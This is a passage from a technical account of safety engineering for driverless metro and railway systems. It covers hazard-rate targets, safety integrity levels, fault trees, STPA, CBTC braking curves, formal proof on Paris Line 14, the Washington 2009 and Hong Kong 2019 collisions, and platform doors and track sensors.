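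A limit on each person's risk can still allow accidents that kill many people. Suppose a commuter spends 220 hours a year on a metro, and a derailment would kill one in 20 passengers on the train. If derailments were the only hazard, the limit would allow about nine of them in every ten million train-hours. On a line where 50 trains run 19 hours a day, that is one derailment every three years. With 500 people on each train, about 25 would die each time. No authority would open such a line. In practice, the limit has to cover every hazard, and engineers tighten it for accidents that could kill many people, but those adjustments then matter more than the original death rate.

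In 2024 Britain's Office of Rail and Road added a comparison with human operation for unattended trains. Under its guidance, the automatic system as a whole must achieve an outcome at least as good as one with human drivers and signallers, and each function that passes from a person to a machine should meet the same standard. A line whose obstacle detectors are worse than an alert driver in daylight would fail on that function, but it could still pass as a whole if its platform doors prevented far more deaths than the detectors missed. The guidance uses "must" for the whole system and "should" for each function, so the overall comparison is probably the stricter obligation.

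Even with this comparison, the operator must still meet the ALARP test, which requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and carry out a risk assessment under Britain's railway and workplace safety regulations. A line that is only as safe as it was with drivers could fail the test if a cheap safeguard would make it safer. Planners also have few records of how well the drivers performed.

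Some requirements for unattended trains go beyond what drivers achieve. In 2022 RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, objected that a driver on a GoA1 train could not meet a requirement on the draft guidance's page about derailments and obstacles, and suggested limiting it to what was reasonably practicable. The published guidance applies that limit to detecting obstacles but not to detecting derailments.

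Main-line railways are further from settling these questions than metros are. In *Issues of safety of autonomous railway operation*, Leso and Kacar (2025) were still trying to define the minimum criteria for accepting GoA3 and GoA4 main-line trains as safe enough.

### From a hazard to a number

The team next uses the chosen test to derive a tolerable hazard rate, the highest hourly rate at which a hazard may occur for the system still to be accepted. It can estimate the risk to people directly, compare the line with existing systems or established rules, or use a qualitative method that produces a list of hazards and rates. The operator normally sets the rates. If it has not, the supplier proposes them or the two work them out together.

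The European Union sets safety targets for technical systems on main-line railways. When a fault could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, designers need not reduce the risk further once they have shown that the fault occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is once in ten million operating hours. *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (Jovicic, 2016) explains how to apply these targets. One in a billion per hour is also the figure most often quoted for metro signalling.

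Each hazard then has one or more functions that must prevent it, and each function has its own limit on how often it may fail, called a tolerable functional failure rate. If only one function controls a hazard, its limit equals the tolerable rate for that hazard. The limit determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL).

For example, a line with 50 trains, each running 19 hours a day, accumulates 50 × 19 × 365 = 346,750 train-hours a year. If a function on each train fails dangerously once in a billion hours, the line will have such a failure about once in 2,900 years.

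| Level | Dangerous failures allowed per hour | Average interval on the example line |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 2,900 to 290 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 290 to 29 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 29 to 2.9 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 years to 3.5 months |

The interval of 2,900 years is an average, so the failure could come in the first week. Over a service life of 30 years, the chance of at least one failure is about 1%. For a line with ten such functions, it is about 10%. Among a hundred such lines around the world, there would be a dangerous failure roughly every three years. Not all of these failures would cause an accident, because a train that loses its protection is usually not about to hit anything.

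As with the early lines, operating experience cannot confirm such a rate. For 95% confidence, the operator would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take the example line more than 8,600 years to accumulate. The evidence therefore has to come from analysis of the design and of how the supplier developed it.

### Splitting the target

When several functions contribute to a hazard, engineers use a fault tree to divide the target among them. The hazard is at the top, and the branches below it show the combinations of failures that could cause it.

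If any one of several failures is enough to cause the hazard, the tree joins them with an OR gate and their rates add up. Suppose the hazard is a train entering an occupied stretch of track, with a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 per billion hours. An error could come from the equipment that detects other trains, the equipment that calculates how far the train may go, or the equipment that commands the brakes. Any of these errors can cause the hazard, so the team might allow the three 4, 3 and 3 failures per billion hours. Each is then a SIL 4 function, because the target is too small to allow anything weaker.

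If a hazard occurs only when two functions fail at the same time, the fault tree joins the failures with an AND gate, and each function can be much less reliable than if its failure alone caused the hazard. For example, two functions prevent a train from moving with a door open. Train protection withholds permission to depart until sensors detect that the doors are closed, and a separate circuit cuts power to the motors if a door is open. Suppose each function fails dangerously once in a million hours, and each fault lasts 24 hours before the system detects it and stops the train.

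While the first function is out of order, the chance that the second also fails within those 24 hours is 24 in a million. Multiplying this by the first function's failure rate gives 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. The failures can also happen in the opposite order, so the total is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. That is 20 times lower than one in a billion per hour, even though each function would need only SIL 1.

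The result depends heavily on how long a fault goes undetected. If each fault lasted a year instead of a day, the hazard rate would be about 365 times higher and the pair would miss the SIL 4 range. Daily self-tests and maintenance inspections are therefore part of the calculation.

It also depends on independence. If one failure in a hundred disabled both functions at once, for instance because they read the same door switch, the hazard would occur at about 10⁻⁸ per hour, some 200 times the calculated rate. NEN's edition of EN 50129 therefore has strict conditions for taking credit for two functions:

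- Each must be able to prevent the hazard by itself, without relying on the other's results.
- They must use different approaches or technologies.
- The team must analyse what could make both fail together.
- The system must detect a fault in either and move to a safe state in time.

Two computers running the same program do not qualify for a lower SIL because, although a random fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other, an error in the program will be in both. The work done before the functions separate and after they come together again, such as writing the requirements and validating the finished system, also has to meet the higher level, because a mistake there would affect both functions.

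### What the number leaves out

The one-in-a-billion target covers only random failures, such as a component wearing out, so it is not a forecast of how often the equipment will let a train do something dangerous. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, a 2019 conference paper by Short, a retired signalling engineer, quotes EN 50126, under which "only random failures are considered" in demonstrating the targets.

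A design error, such as a wrong line of software, is present from the first day and causes a dangerous failure whenever the right circumstances arise. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability of such errors in advance, so the standards control them through the SIL, which prescribes how to write, check and test the design and how independent the checkers must be. The grading is coarse, and Short notes that the software standard EN 50128 had the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although their failure rates differ by a factor of ten.

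Assumptions can also be wrong. The calculation for the doors assumes that someone will find a fault within a day. For the track circuits at Fort Totten, a fault tree that assumed regular use of the operator's better test would have given too low a hazard rate, because the test was little known and not regularly used.

Faults can arise at the interfaces between systems that each work as their makers intended. In Yokohama in 2019, an unattended train ran backwards into the end of the track after a wire carrying its direction command broke and the motors kept their previous direction. A supplier may analyse its own equipment correctly without knowing how neighbouring equipment will respond when a signal is lost.

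EN 50126, in the edition that the Estonian standards body EVS (2024) published, allows safety integrity levels (SILs) only for electronic functions. A fence, a brake pad or an evacuation procedure needs other evidence of safety, so a claim that a railway "is SIL 4" can refer only to some of its electronic functions. iESM, a guide to engineering safety management for railways, adds that controlling design errors does not make a system safe unless the safety requirements were right.

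### Looking for accidents without failures

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at MIT, is the main answer to these gaps. It treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen even when nothing has broken. Fault trees and reviews of component failures start from something going wrong, so they are poorly suited to accidents in which every part works as designed.

The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the railway, with commands going down and information coming back. For every command, they consider four dangers: it may be missing when needed, given when unsafe, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, they work out how each could happen, for example because the controller had the wrong information or the train did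 not respond.

Suzuki applied the method to the plan for automatic driving on the Tokaido Shinkansen, the Japanese high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka. The analysis identified 59 ways that 20 commands could be unsafe. Suzuki then worked out 11 detailed scenarios, most of which involved no failed component.

In one scenario, the control centre sets a limit of 120 km/h over a long section of track because of the weather. Part of the section already has a limit of 70 km/h for maintenance. When the maintenance ends, a controller cancels all the restrictions in that part, removing the weather limit along with the maintenance limit. The train protection, working as designed, then enforces a speed limit that is too high. Suzuki proposes making the controller cancel each restriction individually.

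Another scenario concerns worn brakes. A driver who had to brake harder than usual at every station would report it. The automatic system brakes harder and stops in the right place, so no alarm sounds until the wear is so bad that a train overshoots the platform. Suzuki suggests comparing the braking effort with the expected effort and alerting maintenance staff when they differ.

People can also learn to ignore correct warnings. In a third scenario, a sensor detects a small child between the train and the platform doors, but the platform attendant cannot see anyone, has seen similar alerts before, and lets the train leave. Suzuki proposes requiring the attendant to clear the warning before the train can go.

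The Shinkansen plan is for GoA2 with a driver, so the study is not direct evidence about driverless metros. Several scenarios depend on a driver misunderstanding an instruction and could not happen without one. But the speed limit and brake scenarios could still happen, and a controller resetting alarms remotely could make the same mistake as the attendant. The brake scenario would be worse without a driver, who is the person most likely to notice it.

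The claim that older methods would have missed these scenarios is less well supported. Suzuki did not do a fault tree analysis of the same system, and had to assume some details because the design was not public. The comparison also covers only fault trees and component reviews, but EN 50129 recommends structured "what if" studies too, and a good one might find the cancelled speed limit. STPA does not give probabilities, so it cannot show which of the 59 unsafe commands most justifies spending on prevention.

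Suzuki's criticism of the standards is stronger. IEC 62267 dates from 2009, before railways began using artificial intelligence to recognise obstacles in camera images, and it does not cover the hazards of such equipment. That edition is still listed as current in 2026.

### The case for SIL

Defenders of the SIL method can reply that it works despite its theoretical gaps. Short accepts that nobody can predict the rate of design errors but argues that their effects can be counted afterwards. A failure caused by an unknown software error looks to the operator like any other random failure. If the SIL 4 process let many errors through, dangerous failures should have appeared by now in the thousands of units in service.

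Short estimated that European train control equipment on board trains had run for 300 million hours, and four families of electronic interlockings (the systems that set safe routes) for 410 million. Short knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure of the equipment in these 710 million hours. Cautiously counting one accident instead of zero gives a rate of 1.4 per billion hours. The usual 95% confidence limit for a count of zero is three times that rate, which is still within the SIL 4 band.

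The estimate of hours is rough, because most of the figures came from manufacturers' brochures and, for one product, Short had to guess the number of interlockings from the number of signals. It is probably too low, since it left out whole classes of equipment that might have multiplied the total. Short included some interlockings older than the standards, arguing that the standards recorded existing good practice.

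A bigger difficulty is that SIL limits apply to dangerous failures, most of which do not end in an accident. If one in ten did, the cautious accident rate would correspond to 14 dangerous failures per billion hours, which is outside SIL 4. If one in a hundred did, it would correspond to SIL 2. Short therefore tried to infer the failure rate from the accident rate, using how often trains in Britain passed a stop signal without a collision. Suppliers and railways keep failure records but seldom publish them. Short had heard first-hand of three dangerous failures, one of them during testing before entry into service, but nobody knows how many others went unreported.

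Short also had no usable figures for metros. The count supports how engineers develop signalling equipment for main lines, but a metro's equipment has to do more when there is no driver to notice a mistake.

Even a perfect record would not answer Suzuki's main point, because Short counted only accidents in which equipment failed. In the speed limit scenario the equipment would do what its specification required, so investigators might blame the controller and the accident would never be counted. The two methods are meant to find different kinds of error, and a project can use both. If engineers on a driverless metro found the worn-brake scenario with STPA, they could enter it in the hazard log under EN 50129. If the alarm that Suzuki proposes was needed for safety, it would then get its own failure rate and SIL, like any other function.

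## Proving that the train control system is safe

The functions that keep trains apart normally have to meet SIL 4. To show this, a supplier needs evidence that its method of separating trains is sound and that the computers and software carry it out correctly.

### Locating the trains

A track circuit detects only whether a section of track is occupied. Washington's metro has about 3,000 of them. The NTSB's full report on the Fort Totten crash, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), gives the length of the sections as 39 to 1,565 feet (12 to 477 metres). A train at the far end of the longest section blocks all of it, so the next train may have to stop almost 480 metres further back than it needs to. Engineers call this system of set sections fixed-block signalling. Shorter sections let trains run closer together but need more equipment.

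With CBTC (communications-based train control), each train calculates its own position, typically by counting the turns of its wheels and correcting the count whenever it passes a transponder, a small device between the rails at a known place. The train sends its position by radio to a zone controller, a computer that supervises one stretch of the line. The zone controller works out where the rear of the train is and sets a limit some distance behind it that the following train must not pass. This limit moves forward with the train ahead, so engineers call the system moving-block signalling.

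The wheel count drifts because wheels slip and wear. If the error can reach 2% of the distance since the last transponder, a train that passed one 500 metres ago may be 10 metres from its calculated position. The zone controller has to allow for this error in both trains, so it treats the rear of the first as 10 metres further back than reported and the front of the second as 10 metres further forward. This reduces the calculated space between them by 20 metres.

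A broken wire in a track circuit makes the section look occupied, which is safe. In CBTC, a zone controller that used only current reports would miss a train whose radio had failed. The controller therefore has to keep the track around the train's last position closed, including any distance that the train could still cover under its last limit. The train also brakes if it receives no new limit within a few seconds. Many CBTC lines keep some track circuits, or devices that count axles in and out of a section, partly to find trains that have stopped reporting.

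### The braking curve

A limit of movement is useful only if the train can stop before it. Suppose a train is travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres per second, and its emergency brakes are certain to slow it by at least 1.0 metre per second every second. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate:

22.2² ÷ (2 × 1.0) = about 247 metres

The equipment also needs time to detect that the train is going too fast, cut the motors and apply the brakes. If that takes 1.5 seconds, the train covers another 33 metres, which makes 280. The 20 metres of position uncertainty bring the total to 300.

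The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The guaranteed braking rate has to hold on wet rails and with some of the brakes out of order, so it is lower than the rate trains normally achieve. On a 3% downhill slope, gravity cancels about 0.3 of the 1.0 m/s² braking rate, and the braking distance alone grows from 247 to about 350 metres. Designers also have to consider a fault that leaves the motors pulling during the reaction time. If the train accelerates at 1.0 m/s², it reaches 85 km/h before the brakes act, and the total stopping distance grows from 280 to about 316 metres.

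Train protection makes the same calculation in reverse. From the distance left, it works out the highest speed from which the train could still stop. With a braking rate *a*, a reaction time *t* and a distance *d*, that speed is √(a²t² + 2ad) − at. For the train above, on level track:

| Distance left | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|
| 280 m | 80 km/h |
| 200 m | 67 km/h |
| 100 m | 46 km/h |
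| 50 m | 31 km/h |
| 20 m | 18 km/h |

Engineers call the line through these points the braking curve. Automatic train operation is meant to keep the train's speed a little below it, and train protection applies the emergency brakes if the speed goes above it. Most systems are designed as if the train ahead could stop instantly at any moment. A moving train cannot do that, so there is usually some space to spare.

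The limit can also be the end of the track or a junction. At a crossover, where trains change from one track to the other, the zone controller must let in only one train at a time, even if the trains come from different directions and neither is ahead of the other.

### Faults in the computers

A spring-applied brake is designed to stop the train when it fails, but a computer can fail in a safe or a dangerous way. A faulty memory chip might change a permitted speed of 0 into 55 as easily as the reverse. Designers therefore build the computers to reveal their own faults, and fail-safe equipment then stops the train.

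One common arrangement is two-out-of-three voting. Three computers receive the same information and calculate the answer separately, and the system acts only on an answer that at least two of them produce. If one gives a different answer, the system shuts it out and continues with the other two. If their answers then differ, the trains stop. Two computers whose answers had to match would be just as safe, but a fault in either would halt the line.

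Suppose each computer produces a wrong answer once in 10,000 hours, and comparing the answers reveals the error within a second. A dangerous failure would require another computer to go wrong before the error is found. Any of the three computers could fail first and either of the others next, which gives six possible sequences and a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 1/3,600, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. That is roughly 60 times lower than one in a billion per hour, even without counting the requirement that both computers give the same wrong answer.

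Voting does not protect against a mistake in the program, because all three computers run the same program. Some suppliers have separate teams write different versions, but two teams working from the same faulty requirement can both produce faulty programs.

French engineers used another method in the 1980s, the coded processor, which needs only one computer. It stores each number in a form that allows errors to be detected. Suppose it multiplies every number by 97. It then stores 5 as 485 and 7 as 679, and adding them gives 1,164, which is 12 × 97. A fault that flips one binary digit changes the result by a power of two. No power of two is a multiple of 97, so the changed result is not a multiple of 97 and fails the check.

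A fault that scrambles the whole number would still pass this check about once in 97 times, so real systems use a much larger multiplier. They also add a signature for each variable and a time stamp, which reveal when the computer has used the wrong number or an old one. A separate fail-safe circuit checks the codes and keeps the brakes released only while the codes are correct. Since engineers work out the expected signatures from the source program, the check can also catch errors introduced by the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions.

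### The software proof for Paris Line 14

A program can contain an error that no test happens to trigger. For Line 14 of the Paris metro, a driverless line that opened in 1998, the supplier used the B method, in which engineers prove mathematically that the software meets its specification as they build it. The operator, RATP, had promoted the method. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999), a paper named after the project, presented the result as a successful use of B on a large project.

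Engineers first write a model, in mathematical notation, of what the software must do. The model contains variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, which is a statement that must always be true. For every operation, they must prove that if the invariant was true before, it is still true afterwards.

A much simplified model of train separation shows how such a proof works. Let *L* be the limit of movement for a train and *R* the position of the rear of the train ahead, both measured along the track in the direction of travel. The invariant is *L* ≤ *R*. One operation extends the limit to a new point *x*, but only if *x* ≤ *R*. After the operation *L* equals *x*, so *L* ≤ *R* is still true, which completes the proof. If a programmer forgets the condition, *x* could be any point on the line and the proof fails. A test would reveal this mistake only if it tried a point beyond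 *R*.

Attempting a proof can also expose a gap in the design. Suppose another operation updates *R* when the train ahead moves. If that train rolls backwards, *R* decreases and may fall below *L*, which breaks the invariant. The engineers then have to leave a margin for rolling back or withdraw the limit in time.

The engineers next write a more detailed version of the model and prove that it does only what the abstract one allows. They repeat this step, called refinement, until the model is close enough to ordinary code for a tool to translate it into a programming language, in this case Ada. Line 14's models ran to more than 110,000 lines of B, which were translated into 86,000 lines of Ada. The models required about 28,000 proofs. Software completed more than 90% of them automatically, and engineers guided it through the rest.

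Later testing found no errors in the proved software, and none appeared in the line's early years of service. In *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), CLEARSY, the French company behind the main B tool, quotes an RATP manager as saying in 1998 that "the software was almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY also reports that software first developed with B still controls the trains after the line's extension in 2024. The company benefits from B's good reputation, but RATP had no obvious reason to praise software that had given it trouble.

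The proof shows only that the safety-critical code matches its model. It does not show that the model contains every requirement, that the line's gradients and junctions are correct in the data, or that the brakes will perform as assumed. Line 14 also used a coded processor to deal with hardware faults, which the proof does not cover. In the simplified model, *L* and *R* are numbers in a computer. If equipment outside the computer supplies a wrong value for *R*, trains can collide even though the proof that *L* ≤ *R* is valid.

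### How far railways use formal proof

The method soon spread beyond Paris, and also to lines with drivers. *B in large scale projects* (2007), a presentation by Siemens, which had taken over Line 14's supplier, covers both that line and New York's Canarsie Line. The Canarsie Line is 17 km long, with 24 stations and 53 trains, and runs day and night. Its new control system, which Siemens brought into service during 2006, had to handle trains with and without the new equipment. By then Siemens had a tool that carried out refinement automatically with about 500 rewriting rules, which removed much of the labour that had made proof expensive.

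Engineers have since used a related method, Event-B, on New York's Flushing Line to prove properties of the system's design rather than its code. Doing so requires them to write down each assumption about brakes, radios and staff procedures that the proof relies on. RATP has also developed its own way to prove properties of finished software from suppliers that do not use B.

As of 2026, formal proof is an established option for SIL 4 software, especially among suppliers with French roots, but approval does not depend on it. The European software standard highly recommends formal proof at SIL 3 and SIL 4 but allows other techniques instead, such as static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. Suppliers seldom publish which parts of a product they have proved, so nobody outside the industry can say what share of driverless lines use proved software.

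### What SIL 4 demands of a development team

For many years the standard for this software was EN 50128. Its successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023, with a transition period of about three years. It combines the rules for signalling software with those for software on board trains, which used to have a separate standard, and more clearly allows teams to develop software in repeated cycles. Most of its requirements for a SIL 4 team are familiar from EN 50128.

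The team has to write down what the software must do before deciding how it will do it, and link each requirement to the parts of the design, code and tests that correspond to it. A verifier checks the output of each stage against the output of the previous one. A validator judges whether the finished software does what the railway needs. When somebody changes the code, the team has to work out what else the change could affect and repeat the relevant checks.

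At SIL 4, the standard also bars anyone who specifies, designs or writes a component from testing it, and bars the project manager from overruling the validator. An assessor from outside the project then judges all the work. These rules give several people with different interests a chance to find each mistake, but only if the documents they check against are complete. Even then, the rules cannot show that the software has no errors.

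### Washington, 2009: a train the signalling could not detect

The stray signal that hid train 214 at Fort Totten became dangerous after ordinary maintenance. On 17 June 2009, five days before the collision, a crew replaced one of the devices that connect the track circuit to the rails. To get the circuit working again, the crew raised its transmitter power from 30% to 55%. This was within the equipment's limits, but it made the stray signal strong enough to be mistaken for the real one. In the NTSB's tests, the fault did not hide trains when the power was set to 30% or 60%.

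For the next five days the circuit failed to detect almost every train. An undetected train lost its speed command in the 738-foot section and began to slow down, but it usually rolled into the next section, where the equipment detected it again. The operator of train 214 was driving by hand in heavy traffic and entered at about 25 mph, although the limit was 45 mph. The train was too slow to roll through and stopped entirely inside the faulty section.

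Nobody connected the signs of the fault before the collision. The crew saw the circuit flicker between occupied and vacant and reported it. The maintenance centre opened a work order, but no one acted on it. Other technicians ran a routine check by laying a wire across the rails near the transmitter, as a substitute for a train's axle, and the circuit detected it. After the crash, investigators put a wire in the middle of the section, and the circuit did not detect it.

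Software in the control centre raised about 3,000 alarms a week for circuits that wrongly showed vacant track, but it treated them as minor and cleared them from the screen automatically. The NTSB concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger.

The protection equipment calculated speed commands only from the sections occupied at that moment, ignoring where trains had been a few seconds earlier. If it stopped detecting a train in the middle of the line, it would therefore treat the track as clear. After the near-collisions in 2005, Washington's engineers had written a program that searched stored data for sections that appeared to empty impossibly fast. They recommended running it once a month, but the operator could find no records of these monthly runs. After the crash, the operator ran it twice a day.

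Washington also had a fault tree for collisions, which consultants had drawn up in 1980. It left out failures of the train control equipment, so the operator had no plan for a circuit that failed to detect a train. The NTSB recommended a new analysis of every foreseeable way this could happen, and the permanent removal of that generation of circuit modules. By then technicians had tested 1,482 circuits and found oscillation like that at Fort Totten in 82. The oscillation was strong enough to need correction in eight of these.

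The two events in 2005 are the best evidence here for having a driver. A circuit near Rosslyn failed to detect a stopped train, and then failed to detect the next train that stopped in the same place. Both times the operator of the following train, which was in automatic mode, saw the train ahead and braked. The operators estimated that they stopped about 50 feet and 20 feet short. On an unattended line the same fault would probably have caused a collision.

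At Fort Totten, a curve and a fence hid the stopped train, and its whole rear came into view only when the approaching train was 470 feet away. If the operator had braked at that instant, the trains would still have collided at about 24 mph. If he or she had braked three seconds later, they would have collided at 44 mph. An unattended line therefore needs something more dependable than a driver's eyes, such as an automatic check that every train leaving one section appears in the next.

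The collision is much weaker evidence against automatic driving, because the faulty circuit missed trains whether people or computers were driving them. The collision also has little bearing on CBTC lines, whose zone controllers follow each train individually, except to show that any automatic system depends on accurate information about where the trains are.

### The return of automatic driving in Washington

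After the collision, operators drove every train by hand for more than 15 years, with the protection layer still working. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, a regulator set up after the crash, allowed automatic driving on the Red Line from 9 December 2024, according to its *Red Blue Green and Yellow Line ATO Inspection* (2025). Trains began using it six days later.

Red Line trains then often overran stations. They did so about 220 times between December and April, compared with 144 overruns on the entire network in all of 2023, according to The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025). In April the safety regulator recommended against extending automatic driving to other lines. The first ten days of early running on the Green and Yellow lines had 37% fewer overruns than the Red Line had, and the regulator agreed to automatic driving on those lines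 on 20 May.

Vantuono (2025) reports in *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* that automatic train operation started on the Green and Yellow lines on 23 May and on the remaining three on 15 June. Train operators remain on board and drive by hand in bad weather, when trains share a single track and when people are working on the line. In Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025), WMATA reported no safety problems and no trains passing red signals in automatic mode.

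That record covers only six months and comes from the operator. The overruns are faults in the driving layer, so they are weak evidence about the risk of a collision. They would matter more with no staff on board, because a train that stops past the platform cannot let passengers off until it is moved. Washington now plans a driverless Red Line.

### Hong Kong, 2019: a crossover missing from the data

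In 2015 Hong Kong's metro operator, MTR, ordered new CBTC signalling for seven lines from a joint venture of Alstom and Thales. On the Tsuen Wan Line, each area had three zone controllers. The secondary was an exact, constantly updated copy of the primary and could take over at once. MTR had asked for the third to keep trains moving if the other two failed. None of the supplier's existing systems had this arrangement.

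If the third computer had copied everything, faulty data that stopped the first two could have stopped it as well. The designers therefore had it copy only some data from the primary, every tenth of a second. When it took over, it had to rebuild other data, including the conflict zones, which are places such as crossovers where only one train may be at a time.

The collision happened at 2:44 am on 18 March 2019, when the line was closed to passengers. MTR was running 34 trains under the control of the third computer to practise for a failure of the first two. A train entering Central station at 19 km/h struck the side of a train leaving over the crossover at 31 km/h. The collision damaged three cars of the departing train and derailed two sets of wheels on the arriving train. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

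The *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by Hong Kong's railway safety regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), traced the collision to a software change in July 2017. Because of a coding error, the third computer skipped the routine that rebuilt the conflict zones. It therefore had no conflict zone for the crossover at Central and let both trains proceed. Investigators reproduced the collision in simulators running the same software.

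The developers had not properly documented the change. The design documents listed route requests, route authorisations and limits of movement as data that the third computer would not copy, but left out the conflict zones. The people who later checked the software therefore had no indication that the rebuilding routine mattered. A consultant to the regulator concluded that requirements management, safety management and software development all fell short of EN 50128 and EN 50129, which the contract required.

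In October 2018 the independent safety assessor warned MTR of weaknesses that could lead to an unsafe event. In February and again in March 2019 the assessor doubted that the system fully met the standards. It judged the chance of an unsafe event unacceptably high because so many potential faults had been found in software that already had a safety certificate. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the exercises. The assessor's job was to decide whether the system was ready for passengers, not whether it was safe to run trains for tests.

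EMSD thought that fuller simulation might have found the error, as might an independent software audit that had missed its February deadline. EMSD's consultant doubted that the audit would have found it. Formal proof might also have found the error, but only if the engineers had included the moment when the third computer takes over. They would then have been unable to prove that two trains could never hold permission for the same crossover at once. A proof based only on the incomplete design documents could have succeeded despite the error.

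One driver pressed the emergency stop button before the impact, but the train did not stop in time. The regulator's consultant found that neither the drivers nor the controllers could reasonably have done more. The same collision would have happened on an unattended line with the same software, although nobody would have been on board during a test.

Most CBTC systems have only a primary and a secondary computer, so an accident involving a third is limited evidence about CBTC in general. But the lesson about backups applies more widely. MTR had already held eight exercises without a collision, and in service this error could have caused harm only after two other computers had failed. A line could run for years without that happening, so a good operating record is very weak evidence that software used only in an emergency is safe. Unattended lines have more such software than lines with drivers,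 because they have nobody in the cab to take over.

MTR stopped testing the new signalling on all three lines where tests were under way. It agreed to improve its simulator, to have the safety assessor certify test running as well as passenger service, and to set up a safety committee for tests with the contractor. EMSD (2019) also told MTR not to rely too heavily on its contractor, and refused to let trains run under the new system until it had confirmed the repairs were complete.

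## Keeping people and objects off the track and clear of the doors

Train control keeps trains apart, but it does not detect a tool trolley left on the rails or a person who has fallen from a platform. Drivers look out for these hazards. A driverless line has to keep people and objects off the track, detect them early enough to stop the train, or do both.

| Measure | How it works | What gets past it | What a false alarm does |
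|---|---|---|---|
| Full-height platform doors | A wall along the platform edge has doors that open only for a stopped train | A person caught between the platform doors and the train | Holds the train at the platform |
| Half-height platform doors | A lower barrier, about 1.6 m high, works the same way | The same, plus people who climb over | Holds the train at the platform |
| Sensors on the platform track | Light beams, radio waves or weight reveal a body on the rails | A fall just before a train arrives | Stops trains outside the station |
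| Fences and access alarms | Barriers keep people out, and contacts on gates alert the control centre | Climbers, and objects that fall or that somebody throws | Halts unattended running on that stretch |
| Contact detector on the train | A bar ahead of the first wheels applies the brakes when it hits something | Everything until the moment of impact | Stops the train, possibly in a tunnel |

Most deaths on the European Union's railways are suicides. *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance* (Fredin-Knutzén, Hadlaczky and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,200 to 2,800 suicides a year from 2010 to 2023. All other causes killed 841 people in 2023. These figures exclude metros, but they explain why most research on platform protection counts suicides.

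### Platform doors

Platform screen doors mostly stop people from reaching the track rather than detect them there, so they work whether or not a train is near. Each door has a switch that confirms it is closed and locked, and a sensor that reopens it if something blocks it.

Platform doors also create a risk that someone will be trapped between them and the train. The safety factors Senk lists for Vienna's unattended trains include sensitive door edges and detection of passengers between the train and the platform doors.

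Full-height doors are expensive and hard to add to an old line. Every train must have the same door spacing and stop in the right place, and an old platform may need strengthening. *Suicide patterns on the London Underground railway system, 2000–2010* cites research from Seoul in which full-height doors cost 120–150% more to install than half-height ones. The London study described the installation of doors across the whole network as unlikely in the near future.

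False alarms are frequent because there are so many doors. A line with 30 stations, two platforms at each and 24 doors on each platform has 1,440 platform doors. If 500 trains a day stop at each platform, the doors close 720,000 times a day. If one closure in 100,000 failed to register, staff would have to deal with about seven held trains a day. Operators therefore want a quick way to exclude a faulty door from the check, but doing so is dangerous if somebody is in the doorway.

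### What studies of platform doors found

*Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a scoping review, covers studies of platform doors in Hong Kong, Tokyo, Seoul and Shanghai. The Hong Kong researchers compared five-year averages using data from 1997 to 2007. They found that suicides fell by 59.9% after the doors were installed, with no significant shift to platforms that still lacked them. One study found that the savings exceeded the HK$2 billion cost of installation.

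After platform doors were installed, suicides fell by 76% in Tokyo and 89% in Seoul. The seven that still occurred in Tokyo and the three in Seoul were all at stations with half-height doors. Ten cases are too few to measure the difference between half-height and full-height doors, and if most stations had half-height doors, most of the remaining deaths would occur there anyway. Better evidence that half-height doors protect less well is that five of the seven people in Tokyo climbed over them.

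These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the same years could explain part of each decline. But the declines are large, and studies in three cities found them independently. Most of the trains in these cities had drivers, so the studies measure the effect of the doors, not of driverless running. They also leave out accidental falls, which doors prevent too, and so miss much of the doors' benefit on a driverless line.

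### Sensors at open platforms

Lyon's Line D has run without drivers since 1992 and Nuremberg's U3 since it opened in 2008, both with open platforms. Lyon shines infrared beams across the track below the platform edge, and a person who falls interrupts them. Nuremberg uses a similar system, with radio waves between strips of transmitters and receivers. Vancouver began with weight-sensitive panels in the track bed. When a sensor trips, the control system withdraws trains' permission to enter the station.

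Sensors cost far less than platform doors and work with any train. That suited Nuremberg, which for a time ran driverless trains and trains with drivers on the same track.

Beams are fail-safe in the same way as a track circuit, because a dead transmitter has the same effect as a blocked beam and stops trains. With a sensor that detects a person by reflection, a dead unit gives the same result as an empty track, so designers have to add a fixed target that the sensor must always detect.

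The sensors must detect a small child but not a newspaper or a pigeon, so engineers set a minimum object size. If they set it too low, there are more false alarms. If the sensors at each of a line's 60 open platforms gave one false alarm every two months, the line would average one a day. Each false alarm stops trains while someone checks the track, usually by camera. Controllers who see frequent false alarms may also be tempted to reset the system too quickly.

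A sensor cannot prevent a collision if the train is already too close to stop. With the braking figures used earlier (1.0 m/s² and 1.5 seconds to respond), a train entering a station at 60 km/h needs about 164 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about ten seconds at that speed. Someone who falls at the end of the platform where the train enters, less than ten seconds before it arrives, will probably be hit. If trains come every two minutes and people fall at random moments, about one fall in 12 happens in those ten seconds. People who jump often wait for the train, so sensors prevent far fewer suicides than accidents.

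### Stockholm's cameras

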